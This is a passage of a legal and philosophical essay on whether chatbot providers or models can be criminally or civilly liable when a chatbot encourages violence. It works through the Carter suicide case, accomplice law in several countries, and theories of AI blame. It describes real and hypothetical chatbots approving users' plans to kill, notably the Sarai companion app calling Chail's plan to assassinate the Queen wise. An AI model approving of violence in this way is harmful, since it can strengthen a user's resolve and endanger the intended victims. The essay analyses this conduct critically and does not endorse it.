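A man who persuades his friend to commit murder can be punished even if the friend's free choice breaks the chain of causation. The American scholar Sanford Kadish explained why in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). Kadish agreed that one person's words do not cause another's free act in the way that physical events cause each other. The law therefore cannot hold the persuader guilty of causing the death, as it could if he had set a trap. It needs separate rules of complicity, under which his guilt derives from the crime his friend commits. The friend remains fully responsible for his choice, and the persuader shares the guilt because he intentionally influenced or helped him.

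Courts have faced so much pressure to broaden causation in suicide and drug-death cases because a person who takes his own life or injects himself commits no homicide. There is then no principal crime in which the encourager can be complicit, so prosecutors who want a homicide conviction have to argue that the encourager caused the death. When a user murders someone else, there is a principal crime, and a court has less reason to broaden causation to reach a person who urged him on.

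### Deluded users and foreseeable crimes

The deluded man who attacks his partner over supposedly poisoned water is in a different position. He is mistaken about the facts that make the attack seem necessary, and a court could well find that his act does not break the chain of causation.

His delusion may nevertheless hurt the family's case on factual cause. If he was certain about the poison before he mentioned it, the chatbot's agreement may have added little. The family's case is strongest if he began with a suspicion and the conversation made him certain. Illness also comes in degrees, whereas a choice either breaks the chain of causation or does not. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic and still held him significantly responsible, so a court could not decide the question from a diagnosis alone.

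American civil courts also recognize a broader exception, which applies even when the criminal is sane and acts deliberately. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, says that a crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the risk of that crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington, D.C. had let security lapse despite repeated crimes in the building's shared hallways, and an intruder attacked a tenant there. The intruder's crime did not relieve the landlord of liability, because intruders were the reason the building needed security.

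The same reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot that approves of violence. Approving of a planned killing is careless mainly because the user might go through with it, so it would be odd to excuse the provider because the user did. This is probably the best answer a victim's family has to the claim that the killer's choice broke the chain of causation. The family would still have to show that the approval made a difference and that the provider owed the victim a duty of care.

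### Michelle Carter and Conrad Roy

The leading American ruling on words to someone already inclined to act concerns the suicide of Conrad Roy, 18, in Massachusetts in July 2014. He and Michelle Carter, 17, called each other boyfriend and girlfriend but rarely met, and they communicated mostly by text and phone. Roy had attempted suicide several times since 2012, and each time he had stopped or sought help.

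Carter at first urged Conrad Roy to get treatment. In June 2014 she asked him to join her at a psychiatric hospital where she was to be treated for an eating disorder, but he refused. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019), she then helped him plan his death and played down his worries about his family. When he kept delaying, she complained, made him promise to go through with it, and threatened to get him help if he did not.

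On July 12, Roy began a suicide attempt in his parked truck. He and Carter spoke by phone twice, for more than 40 minutes each time, and no recording exists. Two months later she texted a friend that he had become scared and got out, and that she had told him to get back in because she knew he would "do it all over again the next day".

Prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts covers causing a death by wanton or reckless conduct. She asked the courts to dismiss the charge, arguing partly that words alone could not cause a suicide. In 2016 the state's highest court refused. It said a verdict might depend on the moment when Roy was out of the truck and having doubts. There was evidence that Carter had overcome his will, so his return to the truck was not necessarily an independent intervening act.

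Carter gave up her right to a jury, and in June 2017 Judge Lawrence Moniz found that her texts between June 30 and July 12 had been wanton and reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved that they caused Roy's death. Roy had researched, prepared and started the attempt himself. Moniz called this a "chain of self-causation" and held that Roy broke it by getting out of the truck.

Roy had saved himself, as he had before, and Carter then told him to get back in, knowing that the truck had become lethal and that he was afraid. Moniz found that this instruction caused his death. He also found that it created a duty for her to help Roy, which she failed to meet because she did not call the police or his family, or tell him to get out of the truck. Moniz sentenced her to two and a half years, of which she had to serve 15 months.

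Moniz rejected the argument that Roy would have died anyway, saying it did not matter whether Roy might have succeeded on another day. He relied on *Commonwealth v. Bowen*, an 1816 case about a prisoner accused of urging the man in the next cell to hang himself. That man was due to be executed about six hours later. The court did not treat this as an excuse, although the jury acquitted the prisoner.

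The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld Carter's conviction in 2019. It called causation the difficult issue and did not consider her recklessness a close question. It read Moniz's finding as including coercion, meaning that she had overpowered Roy's will once he left the truck. It also rejected her claim that she had merely encouraged him.

The case therefore helps plaintiffs less than its reputation suggests. The court did not find it proven that nearly two weeks of pressure caused the death of a young man who was already inclined to die, but it found that one instruction did, because he had just changed his mind.

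### Objections to the ruling

Carter's lawyers argued in the *Michelle Carter Appeal Brief* that Roy had caused his own death. They disputed that she had told him to get back in his truck, and said there was no proof that he would have lived if she had called for help. They also argued that the law had not given her fair warning that such conduct was manslaughter.

The objection about the evidence is serious because the case depended on what Carter said in a phone call, and the only direct evidence of it was her own text to a friend. The prosecution itself argued that she had lied to friends by text for attention, telling them two days before Roy's death that he was missing when she was in contact with him. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts answered that the phone records, her earlier messages and the scene of the death supported her account well enough. This evidence shows that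 she was on the phone and had been pressing him to die, but not that he got out of the truck or that she told him to return.

The objection that no one could prove a call would have saved him matters less, because the conviction did not rest only on her failure to act. If she gave the instruction and he obeyed it, that was enough to convict her.

Criminal law scholars Guyora Binder and Luis Chiesa raised a broader objection in *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide* (2019). They called Carter's conviction unprecedented because it treated verbal encouragement of an apparently voluntary suicide as homicide. They also pointed out that if Carter really had killed Roy, her wish that he die might have justified a murder conviction and a much longer sentence. Her short sentence suggests that the court also distinguished between encouraging a suicide and killing someone.

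Moniz's distinction between the texts and the phone call is also questionable. Carter's instruction on the phone presumably had such force because of the earlier pressure, so it is artificial to treat the texts as having caused nothing. The better defense of his approach is that it fits the burden of proof. A judge could reasonably doubt whether Carter had made the difference before Roy left the truck, but had much less reason to doubt it once he was out and frightened.

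A comparable moment in a chatbot case would come if a user backed out, perhaps writing that he had driven home or couldn't do it, and the chatbot told him to go back. The provider's records would normally contain the exact words, so the court would not need to rely on a later confession. But if the user then killed someone else, a court would find it harder to say that the chatbot had overpowered his will. Treating Roy as coerced did not excuse harm to anyone else, because he was the victim, but treating a killer that way would suggest that he was less to blame for the murder.

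## When is it a crime to encourage someone who has already decided?

Suppose a friend, instead of a chatbot, had sent the approving reply to the man who planned to kill his former business partner. If the man went on to kill his partner, the friend could be guilty of murder even if the reply made no difference, because accomplice liability makes a person guilty of a crime that someone else commits. A prosecutor would have to prove that the friend encouraged the killing and meant to. Some countries also punish the encouragement itself, even if the man never attempts the killing. So the man's earlier decision may defeat a family's civil claim without giving the friend a defense to a criminal charge.

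### Why the words need not change anything

In February 1894, four men named Skelton set out from Scottsboro, Alabama, to kill Robert Ross, who had had an affair with one of their relatives. Ross was fleeing by carriage to Stevenson, 18 miles away, and one of Ross's relatives telegraphed ahead to warn him. John Tally, a judge who had married into the Skelton family, telegraphed the operator at Stevenson, asking him not to let Ross get away. The operator held back the warning, and the Skeltons shot Ross dead near the station.

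In *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge*, a majority of the Supreme Court of Alabama found Tally guilty of aiding the murder and removed him from office. The case was an impeachment, but the court applied the criminal standard of proof. Ross might well have died even with the warning, but the majority thought it enough that Tally had made the killing easier by depriving Ross of "a single chance of life". One judge dissented, partly because he doubted the operator would have delivered the warning before the shooting began.

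In the court's view, a person who counsels a murder is likewise guilty even if the murder would probably have happened without his advice. But the killer has to know about the encouragement. Tally had also kept watch at the Scottsboro telegraph office, which could not have encouraged the Skeltons because they didn't know about it. The court cited an earlier Alabama case in which a man named Cabbell came across a mob attacking a prisoner and said, "That is right, kill him". He could not be found guilty of aiding the assault without proof that someone in the mob had heard him. A chatbot's reply nearly always meets this requirement because it appears on the user's screen.

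Attending an illegal performance can also count as encouragement. The American saxophonist Coleman Hawkins played a concert in London although the terms of his entry to the United Kingdom barred him from working. Herbert Wilcox, who owned a jazz magazine, knew that the performance was illegal, bought a ticket and later published an admiring article. In *Wilcox v Jeffery* (1951), the court upheld Wilcox's conviction for aiding and abetting the immigration offense, even though Hawkins would presumably have played without him there.

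Wilcox's case gives little support to the idea that silence alone is encouragement. There was no evidence that he applauded or protested, according to PastPaperHero's study note *Wilcox v. Jeffery*, and the court remarked that booing might have helped his defense. When a model ignores a user's threat and drafts his bank letter, its response also expresses neither approval nor disapproval. But mere presence at a crime is not enough for guilt, and Wilcox had paid to attend the illegal performance and meant to write about it.

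Toulson (2011), in *Stringer v R*, explained why English prosecutors need not prove that encouragement had any effect. A father and son had joined a companion in chasing a man, and the companion stabbed the man to death. Their lawyers argued that the chase was too remote from the killing. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the killer had "the comfort and spur of knowing that he was not on his own". Toulson reasoned that a person who encourages a crime has involved himself in it, which justifies punishing him even if the crime would have happened anyway. There must still be some link between the encouragement and the crime, so an unposted letter of encouragement does not count unless the killer happens to find and read it.

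The rule also has a practical justification. If ten people cheer on an attacker, each can say that the other nine would have been enough, so all ten might escape conviction under a strict causation test.

In *R v Calhaem* (1985), the English Court of Appeal held that a person can be guilty of counseling a murder even if the advice did not cause the killing. A woman had hired a man to kill her rival. He claimed that he had decided not to do it, that he went to the rival's house only to make it look as if he had tried, and that he killed her in a frenzy when she screamed. The court upheld the woman's murder conviction.

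This can look harsh, since a person may receive a murderer's sentence for words that changed nothing. But a speaker may not be liable if the encouragement has faded into mere background by the time of the crime, or if some overwhelming later event has overtaken it. In a 1672 case, a highwayman who left his companions before they robbed anyone was not an accomplice to the robbery they committed later that day. Still, a court that doesn't ask what difference the words made relies heavily on the speaker's state of mind to separate the guilty from the merely foolish.

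### What an English accomplice must intend

For about thirty years, English law set a low standard for accomplice liability in some murder cases. Under *Chan Wing-Siu*, a 1984 Privy Council decision, when two people set out to commit one crime and one of them went on to commit murder, the other was also guilty of murder if he had foreseen that this might happen and carried on.

In *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Jogee had stood outside a house, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement to his friend Hirsi, who was inside the front door with a kitchen knife. Hirsi stabbed a man to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he encouraged Hirsi and realized that Hirsi might stab the man with intent to cause him really serious harm. The Supreme Court held that realizing this was only evidence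 of intention, though it might be strong evidence. At a retrial, the jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead.

Under the rule after *Jogee*, an accomplice must have encouraged or assisted the crime and intended to do so, knowing any existing facts that made the act a crime. If the crime requires a particular intention, as murder does, he must also have intended to encourage the other person to act with that intention.

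A person can be guilty of encouraging a crime without wanting it to happen. Hughes and Toulson give the example of an arms supplier, who may intend to help his customer commit a crime without caring whether the customer goes through with it. Someone who voices approval of a planned killing is not guilty merely because he knew that the listener might carry it out, but indifference to the victim's fate is not a defence. If he believed that the listener was serious and told him the plan was wise, a jury would have good reason to infer that he meant to encourage the listener.

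### Encouragement that no crime follows

A person can be an accomplice only if a crime takes place. But Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, creates offenses that a person can commit by encouraging a crime, whether or not anyone acts on the encouragement. Lawyers call such offenses inchoate, meaning that they punish a step toward a crime that may never take place.

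Section 44 covers a person who does something capable of encouraging or assisting an offense and intends to encourage or assist it. As in *Jogee*, it is not enough that the encouragement was a foreseeable result of his act. Under section 45, he does not need that intention if he believes that the offense will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 extends this to someone who believes that one of several offenses will follow but does not know which.

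Section 45 suits cases where the listener has already decided, because the more settled his plan was, the easier it is to prove that the speaker believed he would carry it out. In a civil claim, a settled plan helps the defendant, because it suggests that the attack would have happened anyway. A defendant charged under section 45 could argue that the listener seemed too determined for any reply to encourage him, though the defendant would then have to explain why he expressed approval. If the jury believed him, it would have to acquit, because section 45 also requires the defendant to have believed that his words would encourage the crime.

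The Act counts a course of conduct as a single act, so prosecutors can rely on weeks of messages, not just the last one. Encouragement includes threats and other pressure. If the anticipated offense is murder, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, even if the intended victim is unhurt. People who can prove they acted reasonably in the circumstances have a defense, which might protect a police negotiator who plays along with a gunman to keep him talking.

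### Germany and Canada

German law gives more weight to the listener's earlier decision. Its criminal code defines an instigator as someone who intentionally induces another person to commit a crime, which courts understand as leading him to decide on it. A person who has already firmly decided therefore cannot be instigated. German lawyers call such a person an *omnimodo facturus*, Latin for someone who is going to do it in any event. Someone who is only inclined to commit the crime, or is still wavering, can still be instigated.

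In Germany, encouraging someone who has already firmly decided to commit a crime can still be punished as psychological support, which is a form of aiding. An instigator faces the same range of punishment as the person who commits the crime, which for murder is life imprisonment, while someone who only aids a murder normally faces three to fifteen years. If the speaker wrongly thought the listener was undecided and tried to persuade him, prosecutors can charge attempted instigation if the crime is serious.

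German courts also expect evidence that psychological support furthered the crime, for instance by strengthening the killer's resolve or making him feel safer. That is more than English prosecutors have to prove. Some scholars reject the category of psychological support altogether, arguing that a firm decision cannot be strengthened. This seems too simple, because people sometimes abandon firm plans, as Chail apparently did. But the objection does show why it is hard to prove that support strengthened a decision that was already firm.

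The main Canadian precedent concerns a spam email. In it, René Hamilton advertised a credit card number generator to more than 300 people and invited them to imagine what they could do with it. The generator came in a package of files that also included bomb recipes and advice on burglary, and he made at least 20 sales. Prosecutors charged him with counseling four crimes, though no one was shown to have committed any of them.

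In *R. v. Hamilton* (2005), six of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial on the charge of counseling fraud. They held that counseling a crime means deliberately encouraging or actively inducing it, not merely describing it. The person must also either intend the crime to take place or knowingly counsel it while aware of an unjustified risk that it is likely to happen as a result. This standard is lower than the English one under section 44 because conscious risk-taking can be enough.

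The trial judge had acquitted Hamilton of counseling fraud because his motivation was "monetary". The majority thought this confused motive with intent, since someone may want a crime to happen because it will make him money. They left the other three acquittals in place. Hamilton had testified that he never read the files about bombs and burglary.

Three judges dissented. They would have required that the speaker intend to persuade the listener, because they feared that a lower standard would punish too much speech. On their view, a careless remark to an angry man would not be a crime even if the speaker knew the danger. But under the majority's test, a speaker who thought the listener had already decided, and would go ahead whatever anyone told him, could deny being aware of any risk that his words would lead to a crime. The majority quoted Canada's Law Reform Commission, which justified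 punishing people who counsel crimes by arguing that they make harm more likely. That argument is weak when the listener is certain to act, but a speaker can seldom know this.

### Conscious and culpable participation in American law

The US Supreme Court has recently considered accomplice liability in two civil suits against companies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies had aided the group by letting its supporters use their platforms and by recommending its content. The court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another person's wrongdoing.

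The companies offered their services to almost anyone with an internet connection, and their algorithms treated the group's posts like any others. The relatives did not allege that the companies gave the group special treatment or had any role in planning the attack. In the court's view, the companies passively failed to remove the group's supporters, and no separate legal duty required them to act. If that failure were enough to make them accomplices, a phone company could be an accomplice to any crime its customers discussed on its lines.

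The court contrasted the platforms with the defendant in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), who had spent years keeping the accounts and handling the proceeds for her partner, a burglar. An appeals court held her liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she was not there and had not planned it. Her help was regular and personal, and she must have known he was making his money through crime. The appeals court also observed that words can be enough for liability if they give someone the idea of a wrongful act and come from a person who appears to have authority. A family relying on that remark could more easily apply it to a user who had no plan than to one who had already chosen a date.

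Two years after *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar principles in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that seven American gun manufacturers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying drug cartels. SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) reports that the court unanimously rejected the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan as writing that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice merely by failing to make independent retailers obey the law.

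According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, Mexico had not named specific dealers or transactions, and its allegations amounted to indifference or a failure to take preventive steps. Under an older formula that Kagan used, an accomplice must take part in the crime, wish to bring it about, and try to make it succeed. A company that sells to everyone, knowing that some customers will misuse what they buy, does not usually meet that standard.

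These rulings help a provider accused only of making a chatbot available to the public, but they help less when the accusation concerns the chatbot's replies. Twitter carried messages that its users had written, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply to a person who has just announced a plan. Freshfields' *What exactly is aiding and abetting anyway* (2025) reports that lower courts have applied *Taamneh* differently depending on whether a plaintiff alleges active misconduct or a passive failure to act. A family suing the provider would want to argue that an approving reply is active misconduct. The family would still have to show that the provider participated consciously, which is hard if nobody at the company knew of the conversation.

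Most American murder prosecutions are brought under state law, and many states require an accomplice to have acted with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. For federal crimes, the Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that a person who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it has the necessary intention. American prosecutors would also have to overcome the constitutional protection of speech.

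### If a person had typed Sarai's replies

Krook argues that a human who encouraged Chail as Sarai did would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The argument relies on *R v Giannetto*, an English appeal about a man convicted of murdering his wife. The trial judge had told the jury that if a husband learns from someone that they are going to kill his wife, answering "oh goody" is enough to involve him in the murder, and the Court of Appeal approved this. By that measure, Sarai clearly encouraged Chail by telling him that his plan to assassinate the Queen was very wise.

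*The AI Criminal Mastermind* contains some errors. Krook writes that Chail was arrested at Buckingham Palace and that Sarai reassured him about getting in there, but Chail went to Windsor Castle. Krook uses "accessory before the fact" as the current English term, although it belongs to the old law of felonies. Later, discussing users who commit crimes through AI agents, he relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* for the rule that foreseeing a further crime is enough for liability, which *Jogee* had rejected ten years earlier. None of these errors defeats the argument about Sarai. A more serious weakness is that Krook lists intention as a requirement but never asks what a person typing Sarai's replies would have known or intended.

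The conduct element in English law is fairly easy to satisfy. Chail pleaded guilty to a Treason Act offense, so there was a crime to encourage. The chatbot's approving replies reached him in the three weeks before he went to Windsor, which is recent enough to be more than background. He had formed his plan before he received them, but the prosecution would not have to prove that the replies affected him.

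English courts generally expect someone who withdraws encouragement to do so clearly and in time. The two messages that opposed Chail's own death, which a defense lawyer would cite, do not seem to meet that standard. Neither opposed killing the Queen, and the first came before the remark that his plan was wise, so it could not have withdrawn that remark.

The mental element depends on what the person typing the replies wanted and believed. A person who shared Chail's grievance and wanted the Queen dead would be guilty under almost any of these rules. Someone who thought the conversation was a game would have a strong defense, since Chail also identified with a *Star Wars* villain he had invented and was talking to a companion app, where people often role-play. Even if their replies were careless, they would not have intended to encourage a real attack or believed that one would take place.

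The difficult case is someone who is paid to keep customers happy and believes Chail really intends to attack the Queen. This person doesn't want her hurt but expresses approval so that Chail keeps subscribing.

| Rule | What the words must do | State of mind required | Paid typist who believed Chail |
|---|---|---|---|
| English accomplice liability | Encourage him, with no proof of effect | Intention to encourage the crime | Probably guilty, if the jury infers intention |
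| *Serious Crime Act*, section 45 | Be capable of encouraging him | Belief that he will act and that the words will encourage him | Probably guilty |
| German psychological support | Strengthen his resolve | Intention, which includes knowingly accepting the possibility | Doubtful, because the effect is hard to prove |
| Canadian counseling | Deliberately encourage or actively induce the crime | Intention, or conscious disregard of a serious risk | Probably guilty |
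| American federal aiding and abetting | Encourage the crime | Wish for it to succeed, or active participation with full knowledge | Uncertain |

His commercial motive would not excuse him in Canada, given what the majority wrote about Hamilton's motive. In Germany, a court would first have to decide whether Chail was an *omnimodo facturus*, someone already resolved to commit the crime. He had a weapon and had been planning for most of the year, but he also asked Sarai whether he had to try, which could suggest he was still wavering. If he had already decided, a prosecutor would need proof that the replies strengthened his resolve. The psychiatrist Nigel Blackwood's opinion that they "may have" done so would probably not be enough by itself.

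Section 45 could also expose the typist to a much longer sentence than Chail faced for the Treason Act offense. As an accomplice to that offense, the typist would face the same seven-year maximum as Chail. But Chail had told Sarai that he meant to assassinate the Queen, so the anticipated offense under section 45 would be murder, and the typist's maximum sentence would be life. It would not matter that Chail gave himself up before hurting anyone.

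### No guilty mind to prosecute

All these offenses require a guilty mind. The English and American rules mostly require intention or knowledge. The Canadian majority accepted less, but still required the speaker to be aware of the risk. Nobody can prosecute a language model, and people dispute whether one can intend, believe or be aware of anything in the relevant sense.

In criminal law, a person with a guilty mind can sometimes be guilty of a crime carried out by someone without one. Krook describes the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder although he never gave the child the apple. Lawyers call a person in the wife's position an innocent agent. The doctrine would fit someone who deliberately set up a chatbot to push a particular man toward murder.

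Saunders's case does not fit an ordinary provider. Saunders meant to kill when he poisoned the apple, whereas a company that trains a companion chatbot to be agreeable may not have thought about killing at all. Section 66 of the *Serious Crime Act* covers someone who arranges for another person to give encouragement, but a chatbot is not a person, and the arranger would still need the intention or belief that the other sections require. Prosecutors investigating a provider, as Florida's are, have to look for a guilty mind among people who work there and may never have seen the conversation.

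## Can the model itself be culpable?

English prosecutors cannot charge a nine-year-old with a crime, but a nine-year-old who encourages a fight can still deserve some blame. Similarly, a language model might deserve blame for approving of a killing even though nobody can prosecute it. Whether it does also matters for people, because its provider may use the model's culpability as an excuse. If the model is not to blame, the blame belongs either to people or to nobody.

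### The usual conditions for blame

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone blameworthy, but most accounts combine some of four conditions: the person controlled what they did, knew or should have known what they were doing, could recognize reasons against it and act on them, and showed ill will or indifference toward the people affected. Someone who meets these conditions may still have a justification or an excuse, which is why *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame.

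In the invented case of the man who kills his former business partner, the model replied that his anger made complete sense and that it takes strength to stop waiting for others.

Whether the model controlled that reply is disputed. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software then picks one, often partly at random, so the same message can get approval on one run and an objection on the next. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness does not make an act anyone's own. That seems right about randomness, but the random pick is only the last step. The probability of an approving reply depends on the conversation and the model's training, much as a person's answer depends on what they hear and how they grew up.

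In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List offers a more permissive test. Under this test, a system has free will if the best explanation of its behavior treats it as an agent with goals, real alternatives and control over which one it takes. He points out that human bodies, like AI systems, consist of mindless parts. He does not claim that any current system passes, and he treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List confuses free will with merely working autonomously.

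As for knowledge, the man had typed that he was going to kill his partner. A current model can restate that threat and explain what would follow from it. It may not be able to tell a real threat from a story or an outburst, but a stranger on the phone would have the same trouble. Keshet objects more fundamentally that a model's words, like a thermometer's reading, have meaning only for the people who read them. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

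The comparison is strained because a user can ask a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, to reconsider. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn only by predicting the next word of existing text, but providers commonly train chatbots further on the model's own replies, which people or other programs have scored. This weakens an argument that relies on how models learn, although it does not show that the words mean anything to the model.

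Models respond to reasons fairly well, at least when prompted. If the man had asked directly whether the killing would be wrong, a current model would usually have said yes. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without having a stable one of their own, and counts their failures as evidence against robust moral competence. People are inconsistent too, and we blame them for ignoring reasons they could have seen. A model that condemns murder when asked but praises it when flattering a user seems to have some of the capacity that blame requires, though not reliably.

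The last condition is the hardest for a model to meet. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference people show one another. A friend who typed the same reply because he didn't care whether the partner lived would show contempt for the partner's life. It is unclear whether a model's approval expresses any attitude. Nobody calls a falling rock callous toward the climber below, because indifference is a fault only in something that could have cared. No one has a reliable way to check whether a language model could care. That is a good reason not to blame current models in the full sense, though it doesn't prove that no model could ever deserve such blame.

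### If the model is a tool

Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. Existing law is largely consistent with this. Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Wherever the law has ruled on AI, it has treated AI as an object. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible person, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of a dog, and if they find none they treat the harm as an accident.

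In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no one who can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine, however, changes its behavior with experience, and nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has learned. Matthias imagines an elevator that has taught itself to manage a building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the operator did not choose it, so it would be unjust to blame either of them.

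A provider could say the same about the approving reply, since no engineer wrote it and nobody could have predicted its exact words. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how engineers, designers, platform owners, regulators and users can each point to the system's complexity to reduce their share of the blame.

The best answer is that a provider can often predict how many bad replies its model will give, even if it can't predict which ones. Suppose its tests show that the model approves of one in 50 plans to kill someone, and 10,000 users announce such a plan each week. If the model approves at the same rate with real users as with testers, the provider can expect about 200 approving replies a week. Matthias considered a similar answer in a footnote and rejected it because a statistic can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. His point is fair when the blame is for one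 sentence to one man, but someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road is to blame even though he can't tell which car he will hit. Matthias also allowed that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers.

This leaves a much smaller gap, for cases where a provider tested thoroughly and took sensible precautions, but the model failed in a way nobody could have expected. In those cases, it may be correct to blame no one. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of her own, and society bears the cost. A bereaved family would still need compensation, which the law can provide without blaming anyone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union is applying strict liability to AI products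 released from December 9, 2026.

### Answerable in a thinner sense

Some philosophers think a machine could be responsible in a less demanding sense. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) argues that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that everyday practices of praise and blame set a lower standard for responsibility than philosophers usually do. A robot that reliably followed moral rules might meet that standard without consciousness or empathy.

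Answerability is one candidate for this thinner responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is about the people in charge of AI systems, explains that someone is answerable if others can reasonably demand their reasons, and that this does not by itself make them blameworthy. A user can ask a chatbot why it approved of his plan, but its explanation is newly generated text that may have little to do with what produced the original reply.

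This approach lets people criticize the reply itself without first proving that the provider did anything wrong. But it gives the victim's family very little. The model can apologize and the provider can retrain it, but retraining is a change the provider makes to its own product. Presenting retraining as holding the model to account could distract from the provider's own decisions.

### Would legal personhood help?

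The law already treats companies as legal persons, and some scholars have proposed a similar status for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons". The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has gone further and proposed direct criminal liability for AI.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal personhood. Lawmakers create fictional persons, such as companies, to organize rights and duties among people, but they recognize human beings as persons because of what human beings are. Giving a model the first kind of status would not show that it deserved blame. Several countries have created legal persons to represent rivers, and nobody thinks a river is culpable for a flood. The second kind would be relevant to blame, but a model would first need to have the nature that justifies it, so its legal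 status would depend on the answer to the moral question.

The practical case for personhood is strongest when no human can be held responsible for the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses the problem of an AI that causes harm and has no identifiable owner. A commercial chatbot, however, has an identifiable provider with assets. Making the chatbot a separate person might even hurt victims, because a family could win its case against the model but collect nothing if the model had no assets.

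Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. A chatbot with legal personhood would still need officeholders, presumably the provider's staff.

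Legislators could also impose duties on AI without making it blameworthy. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. This would give providers a clear standard, since encouraging murder is illegal for a person. Enforcing it would again mean acting against the provider.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that current programs have no intentions in the human sense, but they don't want this to protect the companies that use them. They suggest that courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, courts could ignore intention and require the people who design, maintain and deploy the program to take reasonable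 care, even where a human speaker would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. They think that the law requires those mental states largely to protect human liberty, and that a program has no liberty to protect.

Ayres and Balkin work through examples from defamation and copyright law. The copyright example is closer to a chatbot encouraging violence, because a person who deliberately encourages others to infringe copyright can be liable for the infringement. Ayres and Balkin say that a language model cannot have this intention, and that courts should examine whether people designed and used it reasonably.

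The two methods would treat the reply to the man with the grudge very differently. Under the first, a court would presume that the model intended to strengthen his resolve, since that is the foreseeable effect of telling a man with a plan that it takes strength to act. This presumption would satisfy the intention requirement for accomplice liability, even though no human would have had that intention. Convicting the provider of murder on that basis would be far too harsh, because the company might have known nothing of the risk. Courts should also be less willing to accept a presumption in place of a guilty mind for murder than for any other crime.

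The second method is more promising. A court would ask whether a careful company would have released a model that answered threats this way. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin list duties to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system. They also want warnings, though these would not excuse a careless design. All of these measures extend easily to encouragement of violence. A provider could test its model with simulated users who announce attacks, and fix the failures it finds.

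Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. If a paid typist had carelessly sent the approving reply while doing his job, his employer would generally be liable for his negligence, however well it had trained him. Treating the chatbot like that typist would make the provider liable even if its testing had been excellent, whereas the reasonable-design approach would not. Ayres and Balkin support both ideas and do not say which should prevail in a case like this.

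A larger drawback is that an objective standard treats an honest oversight and a cynical decision alike. That may be acceptable when a court decides who pays, but the standard is a poor measure of culpability, which depends on what people at the company knew.

### What the provider chose

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also focuses on the decision to deploy the model rather than on the model's words. A company is negligent if it misses a risk that a reasonable company would have noticed. It is reckless if it knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and deploys the model anyway.

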